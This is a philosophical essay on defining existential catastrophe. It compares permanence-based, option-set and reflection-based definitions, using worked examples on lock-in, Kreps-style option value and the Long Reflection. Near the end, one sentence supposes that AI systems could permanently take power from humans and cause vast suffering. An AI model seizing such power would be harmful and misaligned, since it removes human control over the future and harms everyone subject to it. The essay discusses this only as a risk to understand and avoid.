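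The answers also depend on when the researcher asks. Forethought notes that Mary I of England had Protestants burned at the stake, and that a few years later Elizabeth I executed Catholics and outlawed the Mass. English people surveyed in 1560 might well have listed permanent toleration of both faiths as a disaster to prevent, and not listed permanent slavery. Surveying people after the lock-in would be even worse, because a regime that designed its own citizens could make them give whatever answer it wanted.

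A definition that relies on the moral views people hold now, before any lock-in, can't identify a lock-in of those same views as bad. MacAskill suggests that moral progress may depend on new generations growing up without too much pressure to believe what their parents believed. If parents could choose their children's values, they might entrench the morality of their time without any dictator forcing them to. Suppose nearly everyone today accepts some practice that is in fact a grave wrong, as many societies once accepted slavery. Making it permanent might be among the worst things we could do, but we would see nothing wrong with it if we judged it by our current moral views.

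Moral agreement can therefore identify the worst regimes, but it is much less reliable for subtler cases. It also doesn't establish how long a regime has to last to count as an existential catastrophe.

### One per cent in total and one per cent a century

In Cotton-Barratt and Ord's Example B, a regime takes over the world and humanity has only a slight chance of ever escaping it. A strict test of permanence can't classify the takeover until the regime has either fallen or lasted for the rest of humanity's existence. Cotton-Barratt and Ord prefer to count the takeover as a catastrophe immediately and call an escape an "existential eucatastrophe", after the word Tolkien coined for the sudden happy turn at the end of a fairy tale. Greaves finds this description natural because it allows both that the takeover was worth almost any sacrifice to avoid, given the evidence people had, and that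 things turned out much less badly than they expected.

Greaves has her own version, *Dictatorship with narrow escape hatch*. A totalitarian regime takes over the world and will very probably last until humanity dies out, but there is about a 1 per cent chance that someone will overthrow it. She thinks such a small chance of escape shouldn't stop the takeover from counting as an existential catastrophe.

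It matters a great deal that this 1 per cent covers the regime's whole existence. If the regime instead had a 1 per cent chance of falling in each century, it would almost certainly fall. With a constant chance h per century, the probability that it has ended within n centuries is

1 − (1 − h)ⁿ

| Chance of ending in each century | Within 10 centuries | Within 100 centuries | Within 1,000 centuries |
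|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 10% | 63% | 99.996% |
| 0.1% | 1% | 10% | 63% |
| 0.01% | 0.1% | 1% | 10% |
| 0.001% | 0.01% | 0.1% | 1% |

Over 1,000 centuries, a regime with a total chance of ending of 1 per cent must be about a thousand times more secure in each century than one with a 1 per cent chance per century. A report that a dictatorship has "a 1 per cent chance of falling" could describe either. (As with the survivors of a collapse, the people living under it might also die out before they got free, which would lower the odds of escape in every row.)

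The constant rate is an assumption and may be wrong. A regime on its way to becoming permanent would grow more secure over time. If its chance of falling was 1 per cent in the first century and halved in each later century, the chance that it would ever fall would be only about 2 per cent. The first-century chance would be the same 1 per cent whether the regime was nearly certain to fall eventually or nearly certain to last, so observers at that time could not tell which was true without knowing whether the regime was becoming more secure.

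People living under a permanent regime might not be able to find out that it is permanent. In Greaves's case of *Secret lock-in*, a world dictatorship has used AI to make itself permanent, and only its inner circle knows. Everyone else joins or supports a resistance movement that they reasonably expect to succeed within their lifetimes, and their descendants may go on hoping for as long as there are people. Greaves would like to say that the catastrophe happened when the dictators took over, and that people who later discovered the lock-in would only be learning of a catastrophe that had already happened. The definition gives that answer if permanence means that a regime will in fact last. If permanence means that people have good reason to expect the regime to last, the takeover doesn't qualify while the resistance still has good reason to hope.

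The factual reading seems better, but it makes the definition hard to use. Ada and Ben could apply it without disputing values and still have no idea whether it was satisfied. Rulers also have a reason to exaggerate how secure they are, since people are less likely to join a rebellion they think is hopeless. The Nazis, for example, claimed that their Reich would last a thousand years.

### What a permanence condition leaves out

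The definition of an existential catastrophe should not require literal permanence. In *MacAskill on Value Lock-In*, the economist Robin Hanson argues that even a power that dominated Earth's civilization for a very long time would face competition from expanding alien civilizations in roughly a billion years, so "forever just isn't at issue". Even if he is right, a billion years of tyranny ought to count as an existential catastrophe if anything short of extinction does. "Permanent" therefore has to mean something like "for most of the time humanity has left".

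The condition then excludes disasters that are enormous but end early. One example is Greaves's case of a sadist whose astronomically many victims all suffer before 2200. In a note she distinguishes two ways to ask whether the loss is permanent. If we add up the value of the whole future from the 2020s onwards, the victims' suffering always counts towards the total, so the loss is permanent. If we instead ask at each later date how good the rest of the future will be, the loss is gone by 2200, so only this second way excludes the case.

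Greaves can accept that because the case is unrealistic, but the second way of measuring also excludes some more realistic cases. A regime with a 1 per cent chance of falling in each century would last about 10,000 years on average. If it had 8 billion subjects at any time, each living for 80 years, about a trillion people would live and die under it. If it then fell and left behind a free and healthy civilization, the rest of the future would be as good as if the regime had never existed, so by this measure its rise wouldn't have been an existential catastrophe.

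Someone who expects humanity to last a billion years could accept this, since 10,000 years is only a hundred-thousandth of that time. But if humanity would otherwise last only another 20,000 years, the same regime would take up half of its future. Someone who thinks a trillion lives under tyranny is about as bad as anything could be won't care what fraction of the future they make up.

An author could replace "permanent" with a specific length of time, such as the thousand years in Caplan's estimate. The definition would then cover the 10,000-year regime, and historians could eventually check whether the condition had been met. But it would not separate good lock-ins from bad ones, since a thousand years of guaranteed peace would also satisfy it.

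## Counting the futures that remain open

Extinction, a collapse without recovery and an unbreakable tyranny would each leave humanity with far fewer possible futures than it has now, though they have little else in common. This suggests a third definition, based on humanity's option set, which is the set of futures it can still reach. In the simplest version, an existential catastrophe is any event that drastically shrinks this set.

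A definition that counts the futures still open covers a bloodless coup that leaves every factory and library intact, because the coup closes off every future in which people govern themselves. The definition also avoids openly evaluative words and doesn't require anyone to list what humanity must regain. If two people agreed on which futures were reachable before and after an event, they could decide whether it was an existential catastrophe by subtracting one count from the other.

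In a 2020 podcast interview, Ord similarly described humanity's potential as a huge cloud of all the futures people could bring about through their collective actions. Extinction would reduce the cloud to a single future, since nobody would be left to make choices. An irrevocable collapse would leave a few meagre options, and a lasting dystopia would trap us in "some very bad corner of this possibility space".

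Ord starts from the set of futures open to us, but he doesn't simply count them. He calls our potential "the value of the best realistically realizable worlds available to us", and in *The Precipice* he writes that losing it means "getting locked into a bad set of futures". "Bad", like "meagre", describes the quality of the remaining futures rather than their number.

### What counts as one future

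In the LessWrong discussion of Cotton-Barratt and Ord's report, a commenter credits Daniel Dewey with an idea closer to a plain count, in which existential risk is a reduction in the number of options available to you. The commenter thinks the idea is "kind of doomed" because anyone who tries to count options objectively will end up counting particles, their possible arrangements, or the energy available to rearrange them, and the result will be "something we don't care about anymore".

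Suppose we count arrangements of matter. A dictator who rules a thousand star systems has much more matter to arrange than a free people living around one star, so the dictatorship has the larger option set. Most of its extra options differ only in where some grains of dust lie. It seems obvious that we should ignore those differences, but doing so requires us to decide which differences between futures matter.

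Economists who study freedom of choice usually start with a given list of options. Ryan (2012), in the lecture slides *Freedom*, assumes a given, finite set of alternatives. That works for a restaurant menu, but for humanity's future, drawing up the list is a large part of the problem.

A list of possible futures might contain one free civilization and three tyrannies that differ only in the colour of their flags. An event that rules out the free civilization removes a quarter of the list. If the free civilization is instead listed separately under each of 97 possible constitutions, the same event removes 97 per cent. Whether the option set has shrunk drastically therefore depends on how finely we divide each kind of future, and most of us would divide by constitution rather than by flag because we think constitutions matter more.

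### Ord's measures and Greaves's objections

Measuring potential by value at least partly avoids this difficulty, because listing a future 97 times doesn't make it better. Greaves examines two such measures that Ord considers in a note to *The Precipice*.

One measure of potential is the value of the best future that remains possible. Potential in this sense can fall but presumably never rise, since a future that was impossible yesterday can't become possible today. A definition that uses this measure therefore doesn't need to add that the loss must be permanent. Greaves compares such a loss to skipping a party where you would have met your soulmate, which perhaps puts a lifelong relationship with that person out of reach.

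Her first objection is that, strictly speaking, nothing ever becomes impossible. Even after extinction, a quantum fluctuation, a random event at the smallest physical scale, could in principle restore humanity down to the last atom. This is extremely unlikely, but if all that matters is whether a future is possible, the best possible future is as good after extinction as before, and no event would ever count as an existential catastrophe on this measure. A plain count of possible futures would fail for the same reason.

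The obvious repair is to include only realistic possibilities, as Ord's phrase "realistically realizable" suggests. Greaves replies that the difference between a bare possibility and a live one must be a matter of probability, and that once probabilities matter it is more natural to use expected value. A cut-off does give strange results. Suppose a future counts as live if it has at least a 1 per cent chance of happening. A coup that cuts the chance of a free future from 80 per cent to 1.1 per cent leaves the best live future unchanged. If a failed protest then cuts the chance to 0.9 per cent, humanity loses its potential, although nearly all the damage came from the coup. (Greaves's dictatorship with a narrow escape hatch falls almost exactly on this line.)

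A cut-off also brings back the problem of how to divide up the futures. Every precisely specified future has a probability close to zero, so none would meet the cut-off. We would have to group similar futures before applying it, and again decide which similarities matter.

Ord's other measure is the expected value of the future if humanity follows the best possible policy. This fits one ordinary use of "potential", in which a gifted student who will probably never study still has great potential because of what they could do.

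Greaves objects that many of the outcomes we fear are catastrophes because we don't expect humanity to follow the best policy. Suppose a free future is worth 100 and a permanent tyranny is worth 0. At first there is a 90 per cent chance that countries will refuse to build a total surveillance system that would make tyranny permanent. Then the system becomes cheap and popular, and the chance of refusal drops to 5 per cent. The expected value of the future falls from 90 to 5. But the best policy is still to refuse, so humanity's potential, measured by the value of the best policy, stays at 100.

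The measure may not even detect the tyranny once it exists. If the dictator counts as part of humanity, humanity's best policy presumably includes the dictator resigning immediately. An author could assume good behaviour only from the dictator's subjects, but would then have to decide whether the subjects include the police and the army, because few regimes would last a week if both refused to obey orders.

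Greaves concludes that definitions based on potential are sound if "potential" means expected value, but are then equivalent to definitions that mention expected value directly. Ada and Ben would again have to put a value on each future, and they would disagree.

### How three plausible axioms lead to counting

Economists have a theory of option sets, which they call opportunity sets or menus. Barberà, Bossert and Pattanaik (2001), in *Ranking Sets of Objects*, begin with someone who thinks x is better than y, and ask how that person should rank having only x, having only y, and having a choice between them. They argue that the answer depends on what the ranking is for.

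If a person who prefers x to y cares only about the final outcome, having both options is no better than having x alone, since they would pick x anyway. Ord's best-future measure works like this. If the person might later change their mind, or x might become unavailable, it makes sense to rank having both first, x alone second and y alone last. But someone who ranks the sets only by the freedom they offer might put having both first and treat x alone and y alone as equal, even though they prefer x.

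This last attitude leads to counting. Pattanaik and Xu (1990) introduce three axioms in *On Ranking Opportunity Sets in Terms of Freedom of Choice* that each look plausible, and prove that anyone who accepts all three must rank sets by the number of options they contain, a rule they call the "naive principle".

To see how this works, suppose humanity has three possible futures. F is a free civilization spread across many stars, M is a modest and equitable society that stays on Earth, and T is a permanent tyranny. The axioms are:

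1. Any two sets with only one option offer the same freedom. Being certain of F gives people no more choice than being certain of T.
2. Two options offer more freedom than either of them alone. A choice between F and M offers more freedom than F alone.
3. Adding the same new option to two sets doesn't change which of them offers more freedom.

By the first axiom, F alone and T alone are equal. Adding M to both makes "F or M" equal to "M or T", by the third axiom, so losing T leaves humanity with as much freedom as losing F. Similarly, adding T to F alone and to M alone shows that losing M is equal to losing F. The second and third axioms also ensure that each of these losses reduces freedom. Repeating such steps gives the same result for longer lists, so only the number of options matters.

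The economist Amartya Sen objected that we can't judge how much freedom a set of options offers without considering what they are worth to the person choosing. Under the counting rule, three dreadful options offer as much freedom as three excellent ones. That may be acceptable in a study of freedom, which can treat quality as a separate subject, but not in a definition of existential catastrophe. If humanity secured F for ever, its option set would shrink from three futures to one, just as it would if a tyrant secured T. Counting would therefore class a good outcome as a catastrophe, as does a definition that includes every lock-in, even permanent peace.

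### Weighing options when values are uncertain

Kreps (1979), in *A Representation Theorem for "Preference for Flexibility"*, studies people who choose a set of options now and pick one from it later. Someone booking a restaurant for next month might prefer one that serves both fish and meat, because they don't yet know which they will want. Kreps assumes that a set is at least as good as any smaller set contained in it. He also allows two sets combined to be better than either one alone, which would make no sense for someone who already knew what they would choose.

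Sadowski (2009), in *Conditional Preference for Flexibility*, sets out the resulting formula. In slightly different notation, it is

V(A) = Σ p(s) × max u(x, s)

where

- A is the option set, and x is any option in it;
- s is one of the tastes or value systems that the later chooser might have;
- p(s) is the probability of s, and the probabilities of all the possible value systems add up to 1;
- u(x, s) is the value of option x according to s;
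- max means that we take the value of the best option in A according to s;
- Σ means that we do this for every s and add up the results;
- V(A) is the overall value of having the set A to choose from.

Kreps models an individual's choice, but the same mathematics can represent several value systems that humanity might adopt. *On the multi-preference approach to evaluating opportunities* (Nehring and Puppe, 1999) uses his result to rank opportunity sets by several preferences at once.

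Suppose humanity is equally likely to end up with Ada's values or Ben's. Ada values F at 100, M at 10 and T at 0. Ben values F at 20, M at 100 and T at 0.

With all three futures open, Ada's values would lead to F and Ben's to M. Each is worth 100 by the values that lead to it, so the full set is worth 0.5 × 100 + 0.5 × 100, or 100. If F is lost, people with Ada's values must settle for M, which they value at 10, and the set is worth 0.5 × 10 + 0.5 × 100, or 55. If M is lost, people with Ben's values must settle for F, which they value at 20, and the set is worth 0.5 × 100 + 0.5 × 20, or 60. Losing T leaves the value at 100, because neither Ada nor Ben would choose it. Counting open futures gives the same result for all three losses, since each leaves two.

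The formula also measures option value, the extra worth of being able to choose later. F alone has an expected value of 60 and M alone has 55, but having both available is worth 100, so keeping M open adds 40. This assumes that the people who eventually choose will pick the best option by their own values.

This looks promising as a value-minimal definition. Suppose an existential catastrophe is any event that removes more than half the value of the option set. Ada alone would count the loss of F as a catastrophe, because it takes her from 100 to 10, and Ben would count the loss of M, because it takes him from 100 to 20. Neither loss qualifies under the combined formula, because they are 45 and 40 per cent. Being left with only T does qualify, since it is a loss of 100 per cent, and both of them deplore it. Extinction would qualify too if both gave it a value of 0.

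But the result depends on treating 100 on Ada's scale as equal to 100 on Ben's. Suppose we decide that more is at stake if Ben is right, and double all his numbers. The full set is now worth 150. Losing F brings it down to 105, a loss of 30 per cent, and losing M brings it down to 70, a loss of 53 per cent. Losing M now counts as an existential catastrophe, although the available futures and how Ada and Ben rank them have not changed.

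We can't tell which scale is right by watching how someone chooses between sets. Sadowski points out that in Kreps's formula we can change the probabilities and compensate by rescaling the values. For example, if Ada's and Ben's values each start with a probability of 50 per cent, we could lower Ada's to 20 per cent and multiply her numbers by 2.5, then raise Ben's to 80 per cent and multiply his numbers by 0.625. Every set would keep the same overall value. Someone who ranked the sets this way might think Ada's values fairly unlikely but very important, or might think Ada's and Ben's values equally likely and equally important.

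Later work narrows this gap for individual choosers. In *Representing Preferences with a Unique Subjective State Space*, Dekel, Lipman and Rustichini (2001) use a richer set of choices to obtain uniqueness results that Kreps's model lacks. According to Sadowski, their approach still can't separate beliefs from values, but we can separate them by observing how a person's ranking of sets changes with new information, if it changes in enough different ways. This would reveal the weights that one person already uses, but not which weights Ada and Ben should use together.

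Kreps's rule that a larger set is never worse also means that, under the formula, losing T can at best make no difference and can never be an improvement. Yet many people would give up a great deal to make permanent tyranny impossible, much as someone on a diet might prefer a restaurant without a dessert menu. Dekel and colleagues allow for this by letting the chooser sometimes prefer commitment to flexibility. Closing off T could then be an improvement, but only because the chooser regards T as a temptation or a danger.

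### A value system that prizes tyranny

Ada and Ben agree about T, so tyranny seems to come out as worthless under the formula without anyone having to say that it is. A third person, Cara, believes that the best possible world is one in which a single ruler enforces the true faith for ever. She gives T a value of 100 and the other two futures a value of 0. The table shows the results if humanity is equally likely to end up with each person's values.

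| Futures still open | Number of futures | Value with Ada and Ben | Value with Ada, Ben and Cara |
|---|---|---|---|
| F, M and T | 3 | 100 | 100 |
| M and T (F lost) | 2 | 55 | 70 |
| F and T (M lost) | 2 | 60 | 73 |
| F and M (T lost) | 2 | 100 | 67 |

Losing the possibility of permanent tyranny used to leave the value of the option set unchanged, but it is now the worst of the three losses. Being stuck with T also looks less serious. It used to remove all of the set's value and now removes only two-thirds, because Cara's values would make people content with it.

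Most of us would give Cara's values a probability far below one in three. If it is 2 per cent, and Ada's and Ben's values share the rest equally, losing T lowers the total value by only 2 points out of 100. But a low probability may not keep the loss small if Cara's scale is large. Suppose her values have a 1 per cent chance and she gives T a value of 10,000, because she thinks souls are at stake. The full set is worth 199, and losing T reduces this to 99, a loss of just over half. Under a 50 per cent threshold, making permanent tyranny impossible would be an existential catastrophe.

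The score also depends on what the probabilities refer to. If p(s) is the chance that people will actually come to hold certain values, a regime can improve its score by raising children to share Cara's. If it were certain to succeed, being stuck with T would be worth 100, as much as having all three futures open. To avoid this, p(s) could be the probability that a value system is correct, or that people would adopt it if nobody manipulated them. But then whoever assigns the probabilities has to judge which moral views are likely to be correct, or which influences count as manipulation.

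Another approach avoids having to decide how many of Ben's points equal one of Ada's. *On preference and freedom* (Pattanaik and Xu, 1998) considers the preferences that a reasonable person might have. On a rule of this kind, we count only the options that would be best in the set according to at least one reasonable person's preferences. We therefore have to decide whether Cara is reasonable. If Ada and Ben are reasonable and Cara isn't, the full set contains two such options, F and M. Losing T still leaves two, while losing either F or M leaves only one. If Cara is reasonable as well, all three options count and losing any of them leaves two, so the rule gives the same verdicts as plain counting.

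### Which options are worth keeping

Plain counting also gives an odd account of why extinction is bad. If extinction is bad because it closes off all possible futures, then it is bad partly because it prevents genocides and long periods of mass suffering. Kritika Maheshwari points this out in *If Now Isn't the Most Influential Time Ever, When Is?*, a review of *The Precipice*.

Maheshwari suggests two easy fixes to Ord's definition. Ord could restrict humanity's potential to good futures, "however we choose to understand what 'good' futures are", or say that extinction is bad because it prevents humanity from fulfilling its *positive* potential. Both seem close to what Ord means. Convergence Analysis also reads his definition as being about humanity's potential to cause morally valuable outcomes. But each fix, like Bostrom's addition of "desirable", puts an evaluative word into the definition.

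Ord recommends first making existential risks very small, and only then beginning the Long Reflection, a period of patient collective thought about what humanity should aim for. This order is appealing because it would let us protect our options now and decide later which to use. Cremer and Kemp reply that keeping options open is presumably meant to apply only to morally valuable options. Nobody who worries about dystopias wants to keep them available. To know which futures are dystopian, we must already have some idea of what is valuable, so that judgment can't wait until the Long Reflection.

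The objection is weaker for some risks than for others. Cremer and Kemp concede that almost nobody would want to live in certain futures, such as a nuclear winter, and that an asteroid strike might remove many plausibly good options at once. People could agree to deflect the asteroid without agreeing on what kind of future they want. Excluding Cara's preferred future from the options worth protecting would also be fairly uncontroversial, though it would still be a value judgment.

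The choice is harder when protecting one plausibly good future means giving up another, which Cremer and Kemp expect to happen often. Suppose that nobody can call independent settlers back once they leave for other stars. Letting them go would rule out M, the future in which humanity stays modestly on Earth. Suppose also that the technology and resources for the journey will be available for only another century, so that keeping everyone at home until then would rule out F. Humanity could keep both futures open for at most that century. Counting open futures doesn't settle the choice, because either option leaves two out of three. With Ada's and Ben's original numbers, letting the settlers go scores higher on Kreps's formula, by 60 to 55. With Ben's numbers doubled, keeping them at home scores higher, by 105 to 70.

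## Losing the ability to reflect and change course

Ada and Ben can't agree on which futures are worth keeping open, but they might agree that people should stay able to find out. Ada thinks anyone who studied the question honestly for long enough would agree with her, and Ben thinks they would agree with him, so both can want the inquiry to continue without conceding that the other is right.

An existential catastrophe can be defined as an event that permanently destroys humanity's ability to recognize what is valuable and steer the future accordingly. The aim is to protect the people who will choose, rather than the list of futures they might choose from. Extinction qualifies because it leaves nobody to choose, and a bloodless coup qualifies if it permanently ends honest debate. Losing the chance to build one particular future, however splendid, doesn't qualify as long as people can still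 think about the remaining options and act on their conclusions.

### Bostrom's four conditions

The idea comes from a passage in *Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority* headed "Keeping our options alive". Bostrom suggests there that our present ideas about value may be badly confused, and that we may not yet be able to imagine the best outcomes. He therefore wants humanity to reach a state in which people have much greater insight (intelligence, knowledge and sound judgement), are much better at coordinating across the whole world, and have far more technology and resources, without their values having become corrupted on the way there.

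Humanity doesn't meet these conditions now, so a catastrophe can only take away the prospect of meeting them, just as a collapse can only take away the prospect of technological maturity. An author could instead use as the baseline our modest present ability to reflect and change course, as when we sometimes change our minds about slavery or pollution and then change our laws. That makes the definition easier to apply, though it is less ambitious than what Bostrom had in mind.

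| Condition | A question that would test it | Does the answer require a value judgement? |
|---|---|---|
| Insight | Can people predict what a policy will lead to, and tell whether the result would be good? | Not for the prediction, but for the rest |
| Coordination | Can countries make an agreement and keep it? | No |
| Capability | Can people carry out the plans they agree on? | No |
| Uncorrupted values | Have people's aims changed for the worse? | Yes |

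Coordination and capability are descriptive, but a tyranny can have plenty of both. A world dictatorship with obedient robots would coordinate better than two hundred countries that disagree with each other. To count its rise as a catastrophe, the definition has to rely on the other two conditions.

Insight is partly a descriptive concept and partly one about values. A civilization might forecast the weather a month ahead and model its economy superbly, yet punish anyone who questioned the official religion. Its people would lack the conditions they need to discover that the religion was wrong. An observer could check for those conditions descriptively, for example by looking at whether people may publish unpopular arguments and whether anyone ever changes their mind in public. These signs could show that people are free to look for what is valuable, but not that they will recognize it.

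The condition about values is the hardest to make neutral. Suppose that in three hundred years everyone shares Ben's outlook. Ben would call this moral progress, and Ada would call it corruption. They could try to settle this by asking how people's values changed, not what they changed to. Changes brought about by argument and experience would be acceptable, but changes brought about by censorship, drugs or selective breeding would not. Historians could often tell which had happened without sharing the resulting values.

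But people also disagree about which influences are good or bad. Brauner and Grosse-Holz note in *The expected value of extinction risk reduction is positive* that some people would want to revise their preferences after becoming much smarter and spending millions of years in philosophical discussion, while others would want to keep most of their present moral intuitions and only learn more facts. Ada might welcome a brain implant that made her a better philosopher, but Ben might see the implant as the kind of corruption that the condition should rule out.

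These disagreements about method are probably narrower than disagreements about which future is best, so the definition does seem to depend less on contested values than one that mentions lost value directly. But it is not neutral, because it assumes that our present values may be mistaken, and some people reject that assumption. Cara, who wants a single ruler to enforce the true faith for ever, believes that the important questions already have answers and that further inquiry only tempts people into error, so she would see the end of open reflection as a victory.

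### The Long Reflection

Ord proposes that humanity reach existential security, meaning that existential risk is low and stays low, before it begins the Long Reflection. His plan depends on a similar idea, that a civilization can usually correct its mistakes about ethics if it survives, but can't undo its extinction.

Cremer and Kemp object that judgements about value can't all wait for the Long Reflection. They also find the plan circular. We can't tell whether we have reached existential security until we know what threatens humanity's potential, and the Long Reflection is supposed to establish what that potential is. But the Long Reflection can't begin until we are secure.

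Suppose officials announce that existential risk has fallen to one in a million a year and that the reflection may start. They counted wars, plagues and asteroids, but left out a permanent worldwide ban on altering human biology because they saw no harm in it. A thousand years later, the reflection concludes that the best futures all required such alterations. The officials had underestimated the risk, and they couldn't have known this without the reflection they had postponed until the risk was low.

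Cremer and Kemp concede that nearly everyone would recognize some threats, such as an asteroid, but that doesn't help with a case like this one. Ord has a better reply under the reflection-based definition. Before the reflection, we need to know what would prevent people from reflecting or from acting on the results, but not what humanity's potential is. Similarly, a court can protect jurors from bribery and threats before anyone knows the verdict.

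This answers the charge of circularity but leaves some hard choices. Cremer and Kemp point to Bostrom's "Vulnerable World Hypothesis", which considers extreme surveillance and policing as a defence against technologies that could let a few people destroy civilization. Such surveillance might protect people's lives but also make them afraid to speak, so two people who both want to protect reflection could disagree about whether to accept it. When Ord writes that after reaching safety "we will have time to think", Cremer and Kemp ask who "we" are. Whoever decides which risks are worth running to reach safety will already have made some of the decisions that were meant to wait until then.

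In Forethought's *Viatopia* (2026), MacAskill treats the Long Reflection as one proposal for a viatopia, an intermediate stage from which society is well placed to reach a nearly ideal future even if nobody yet knows what that future would be. He compares it to a good education for a teenager who doesn't know what to do in life, and to high ground for lost travellers. His immediate concern is the arrival of superintelligence, AI far better than the best humans in every field, but the concept doesn't depend on it.

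MacAskill contrasts this aim with two others. The first is to design a perfect society and work directly towards it, which he distrusts because so many past utopias now look horrible. He had already warned against narrow ideals in *Should we aim for flourishing over mere survival*, arguing that we should assume we know almost nothing about what the best feasible futures are like. The second is to solve the most urgent problems one at a time, which he thinks fails when many huge problems arrive together and people need a way to decide which matter most.

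Forethought describes what a viatopia might contain by adapting the philosopher John Rawls's idea of "primary goods", which are things that rational people want whatever else they want, such as health and freedom of thought. The equivalents for a society might include wealth, scientific knowledge, very low catastrophic risk and the ability to avoid wars. MacAskill adds conditions that would help a society steer: many futures stay open, people are able and willing to examine their values, and better arguments tend to win collective debates. He calls the list provisional.

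Most of the items on the list are easier to check than the definition, since nobody can confirm that a society is heading for a near-best future without some view of what that future would be. "Better arguments" has the same problem on a smaller scale. The list also includes enough stability that nobody can easily overturn these arrangements, which is a kind of lock-in. A definition based on reflection can accept this, because it treats lock-in as catastrophic only when it permanently obstructs thinking and changing course. Lasting peace and the permanent abolition of slavery need not do that. This makes the definition better than the proposal to count every lock-in as a catastrophe.

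### What waiting is worth

Option value is an idea from finance that economists have used heavily in studying the environment. The EA Forum's encyclopedia entry *Option value* traces one version to two 1974 papers, one by Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher and the other by Claude Henry. A typical case is wild land that its owner could build on, when nobody yet knows how much the land will be worth in its natural state. The owner can wait and still build next year, but can't get the wild land back after building. A cost-benefit analysis that compares only building now with never building leaves out the chance to learn more first.

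The entry gives a numerical example from the economists Avinash Dixit and Robert Pindyck. A factory costs $1,600 and produces one widget a year forever, starting immediately. Widgets sell for $200 today. Next year the price will change permanently, with equal chances of $300 and $100. At an interest rate of 10 per cent, building now is worth $600 on average after subtracting the cost of the factory. Waiting a year, and building only if the price rises, is worth about $773. The firm loses a year's sales by waiting, but it gains about $173 on average overall because it doesn't build the factory if the price falls.

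EA Forum also warns that writers use "option value" for more than one quantity. Quasi-option value, from Arrow, Fisher and Henry, is what a landowner who hasn't built yet gains by learning more before deciding whether to build. Real option value, from Dixit and Pindyck, compares waiting with building immediately. Quasi-option value can be positive even when the owner should build today, because the profits from starting early can outweigh the value of what they might learn. So even though keeping humanity's options open has some value, it doesn't follow that humanity should do so regardless of what it must give up.

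A simpler example shows what the value of waiting depends on. Suppose an irreversible project will turn out to be worth either +100 or −100, with equal chances. Committing to it now is worth 0 on average. If people wait, they will find out which kind of project it is. Let q be the probability that they would then cancel a bad project, and suppose they would never cancel a good one. Waiting is worth

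0.5 × 100 + 0.5 × (1 − q) × (−100) = 50q

Waiting is worth 45 if q is 0.9 and 5 if q is 0.1. This value depends on what people would do if the project turned out badly. How wise they would be if it turned out well makes no difference, because then they only have to go ahead.

Waiting can even do harm. If people would also cancel a good project with probability w, the value of waiting becomes 50 × (q − w). With q at 0.1 and w at 0.3, the value is −10, so committing without waiting would be better. Kreps's formula never gives a negative value, because it assumes that future decision-makers choose well by the standards used to score their choice.

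### Whether survival keeps the option open

Some philosophers use option value to argue for preventing extinction. Extinction is irreversible, but if humanity survives and the future looks bleak, people can still choose extinction. MacAskill wrote in 2014 that if we continue to exist, "we always have the option of letting ourselves go extinct". If humanity's future is the project in the formula and extinction is worth 0, survival is worth 50q, so even someone who thinks the future is as likely to be terrible as wonderful has a reason to keep humanity going.

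*Extinction risk reduction has little option value*, an excerpt from a 2019 master's thesis by S. T. Rozendal, reconstructs the argument from Bostrom's paper. In shortened form it runs:

1. We are profoundly uncertain about our ultimate aims.
2. If so, our ability to tell what is valuable, and to steer by it, has great option value.
3. Preventing extinction preserves that ability.
4. Therefore preventing extinction has great option value.

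The main objection is that q is likely to be low. To stop a bad future, people would need both the ability and the motivation to change course. But as Rozendal points out, a civilization that was wise, powerful and well coordinated probably wouldn't be heading for a bad future. In most of the futures that worry people, somebody has great power but lacks wisdom, or nobody can coordinate.

It is therefore a mistake to estimate q from how capable future people will be on average. Suppose good and bad futures are equally likely, and people would have the wisdom and unity to stop a failing project in every good future but in only a tenth of the bad ones. The average is then 55 per cent, and using it in the formula gives 27.5 instead of the correct figure of 5.

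Brauner and Grosse-Holz apply the objection to the decision whether to settle space, because they expect most future beings to live in futures where space is settled. To call off settlement for moral reasons, later generations would need good values, an accurate idea of what settlement would be like, a willingness to give up large profits, and enough coordination to stop any group from leaving. Doing better than us on one or two of these wouldn't be enough. If each condition had an independent 70 per cent chance of being met, all four would be met only 24 per cent of the time.

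An example with invented numbers for the value of settling space illustrates the point. In the example, it is uncertain who will control the future and whether, ethically, preventing harm matters far more than creating good things. Each question has two possible answers, and the four combinations are equally likely.

| Who controls the future | Preventing harm matters far more | Creating good matters too |
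|---|---|---|
| Indifferent agents | −100 | −5 |
| Good agents | −10, or 0 if they call off settlement | 100 |

Without the option to call off settlement, the average is −3.75. With it, only the good agents in the left-hand column call off settlement, which raises the average to −1.25, so the option is worth 2.5. If indifferent agents would also stop whenever settlement was harmful, the average would be 25 and the option would be worth 28.75. Most of the possible benefit is therefore in futures ruled by indifferent agents, who would never use the option.

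In a separate model, Brauner and Grosse-Holz assume that the value of the future lies between −0.9 and 0.9 with 90 per cent confidence, and find an option value of 0.07. If those values follow a bell curve centred on zero, the power to cancel every bad future would be worth about 0.22, so their estimate is roughly a third of what future people with perfect judgement and control would achieve. They add that the option is worth more to someone whose doubts are mainly about ethics, because good successors could resolve those doubts, but it is worth nothing to someone who mainly worries that future rulers won't care.

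*The option value argument doesn't work when it's most needed*, a 2023 post on the Effective Altruism Forum, collects several versions of this objection. One comes from Anthony DiGiovanni's guide to preventing suffering on an astronomical scale. DiGiovanni observes that ordinary human values tend not to guide events in the futures with the most suffering, just as they tend not to in futures where humans die out. If people settled distant stars before reflecting enough, the distances might prevent them from later coordinating on any moral aim. AI systems that permanently took power from humans could also cause such suffering, even if humans survived and regretted what had happened.

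Another objection comes from Lukas Gloor's essay *Cause prioritization for downside-focused value systems*, which considers moral views that in practice put most weight on making bad outcomes less likely. Supporters of the option value argument tell people with these views to prevent extinction now and let wiser descendants decide later whether to limit space settlement. In the passage the 2023 post quotes, Gloor replies that descendants would then act on such views "in precisely the one instance where it is least needed", a future that careful and compassionate people already control. Gloor expects most future suffering to come from things going wrong unexpectedly and passing a point of no return.

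Gloor also concedes that option value makes preventing extinction "quite a bit" more important, though not overwhelmingly so. Some risk of terrible outcomes would remain even after a long reflection, and descendants could still reduce it. They would know more than we do, and might discover reasons to think about these risks differently. And if many people concluded after reflection that creating good things matters greatly, the future might contain more of those things than we now expect. Gloor doesn't think a 1 to 20 per cent credence in the view that creating good things matters greatly is enough for option value to make preventing extinction the top priority. With a larger credence, option value becomes an important consideration.

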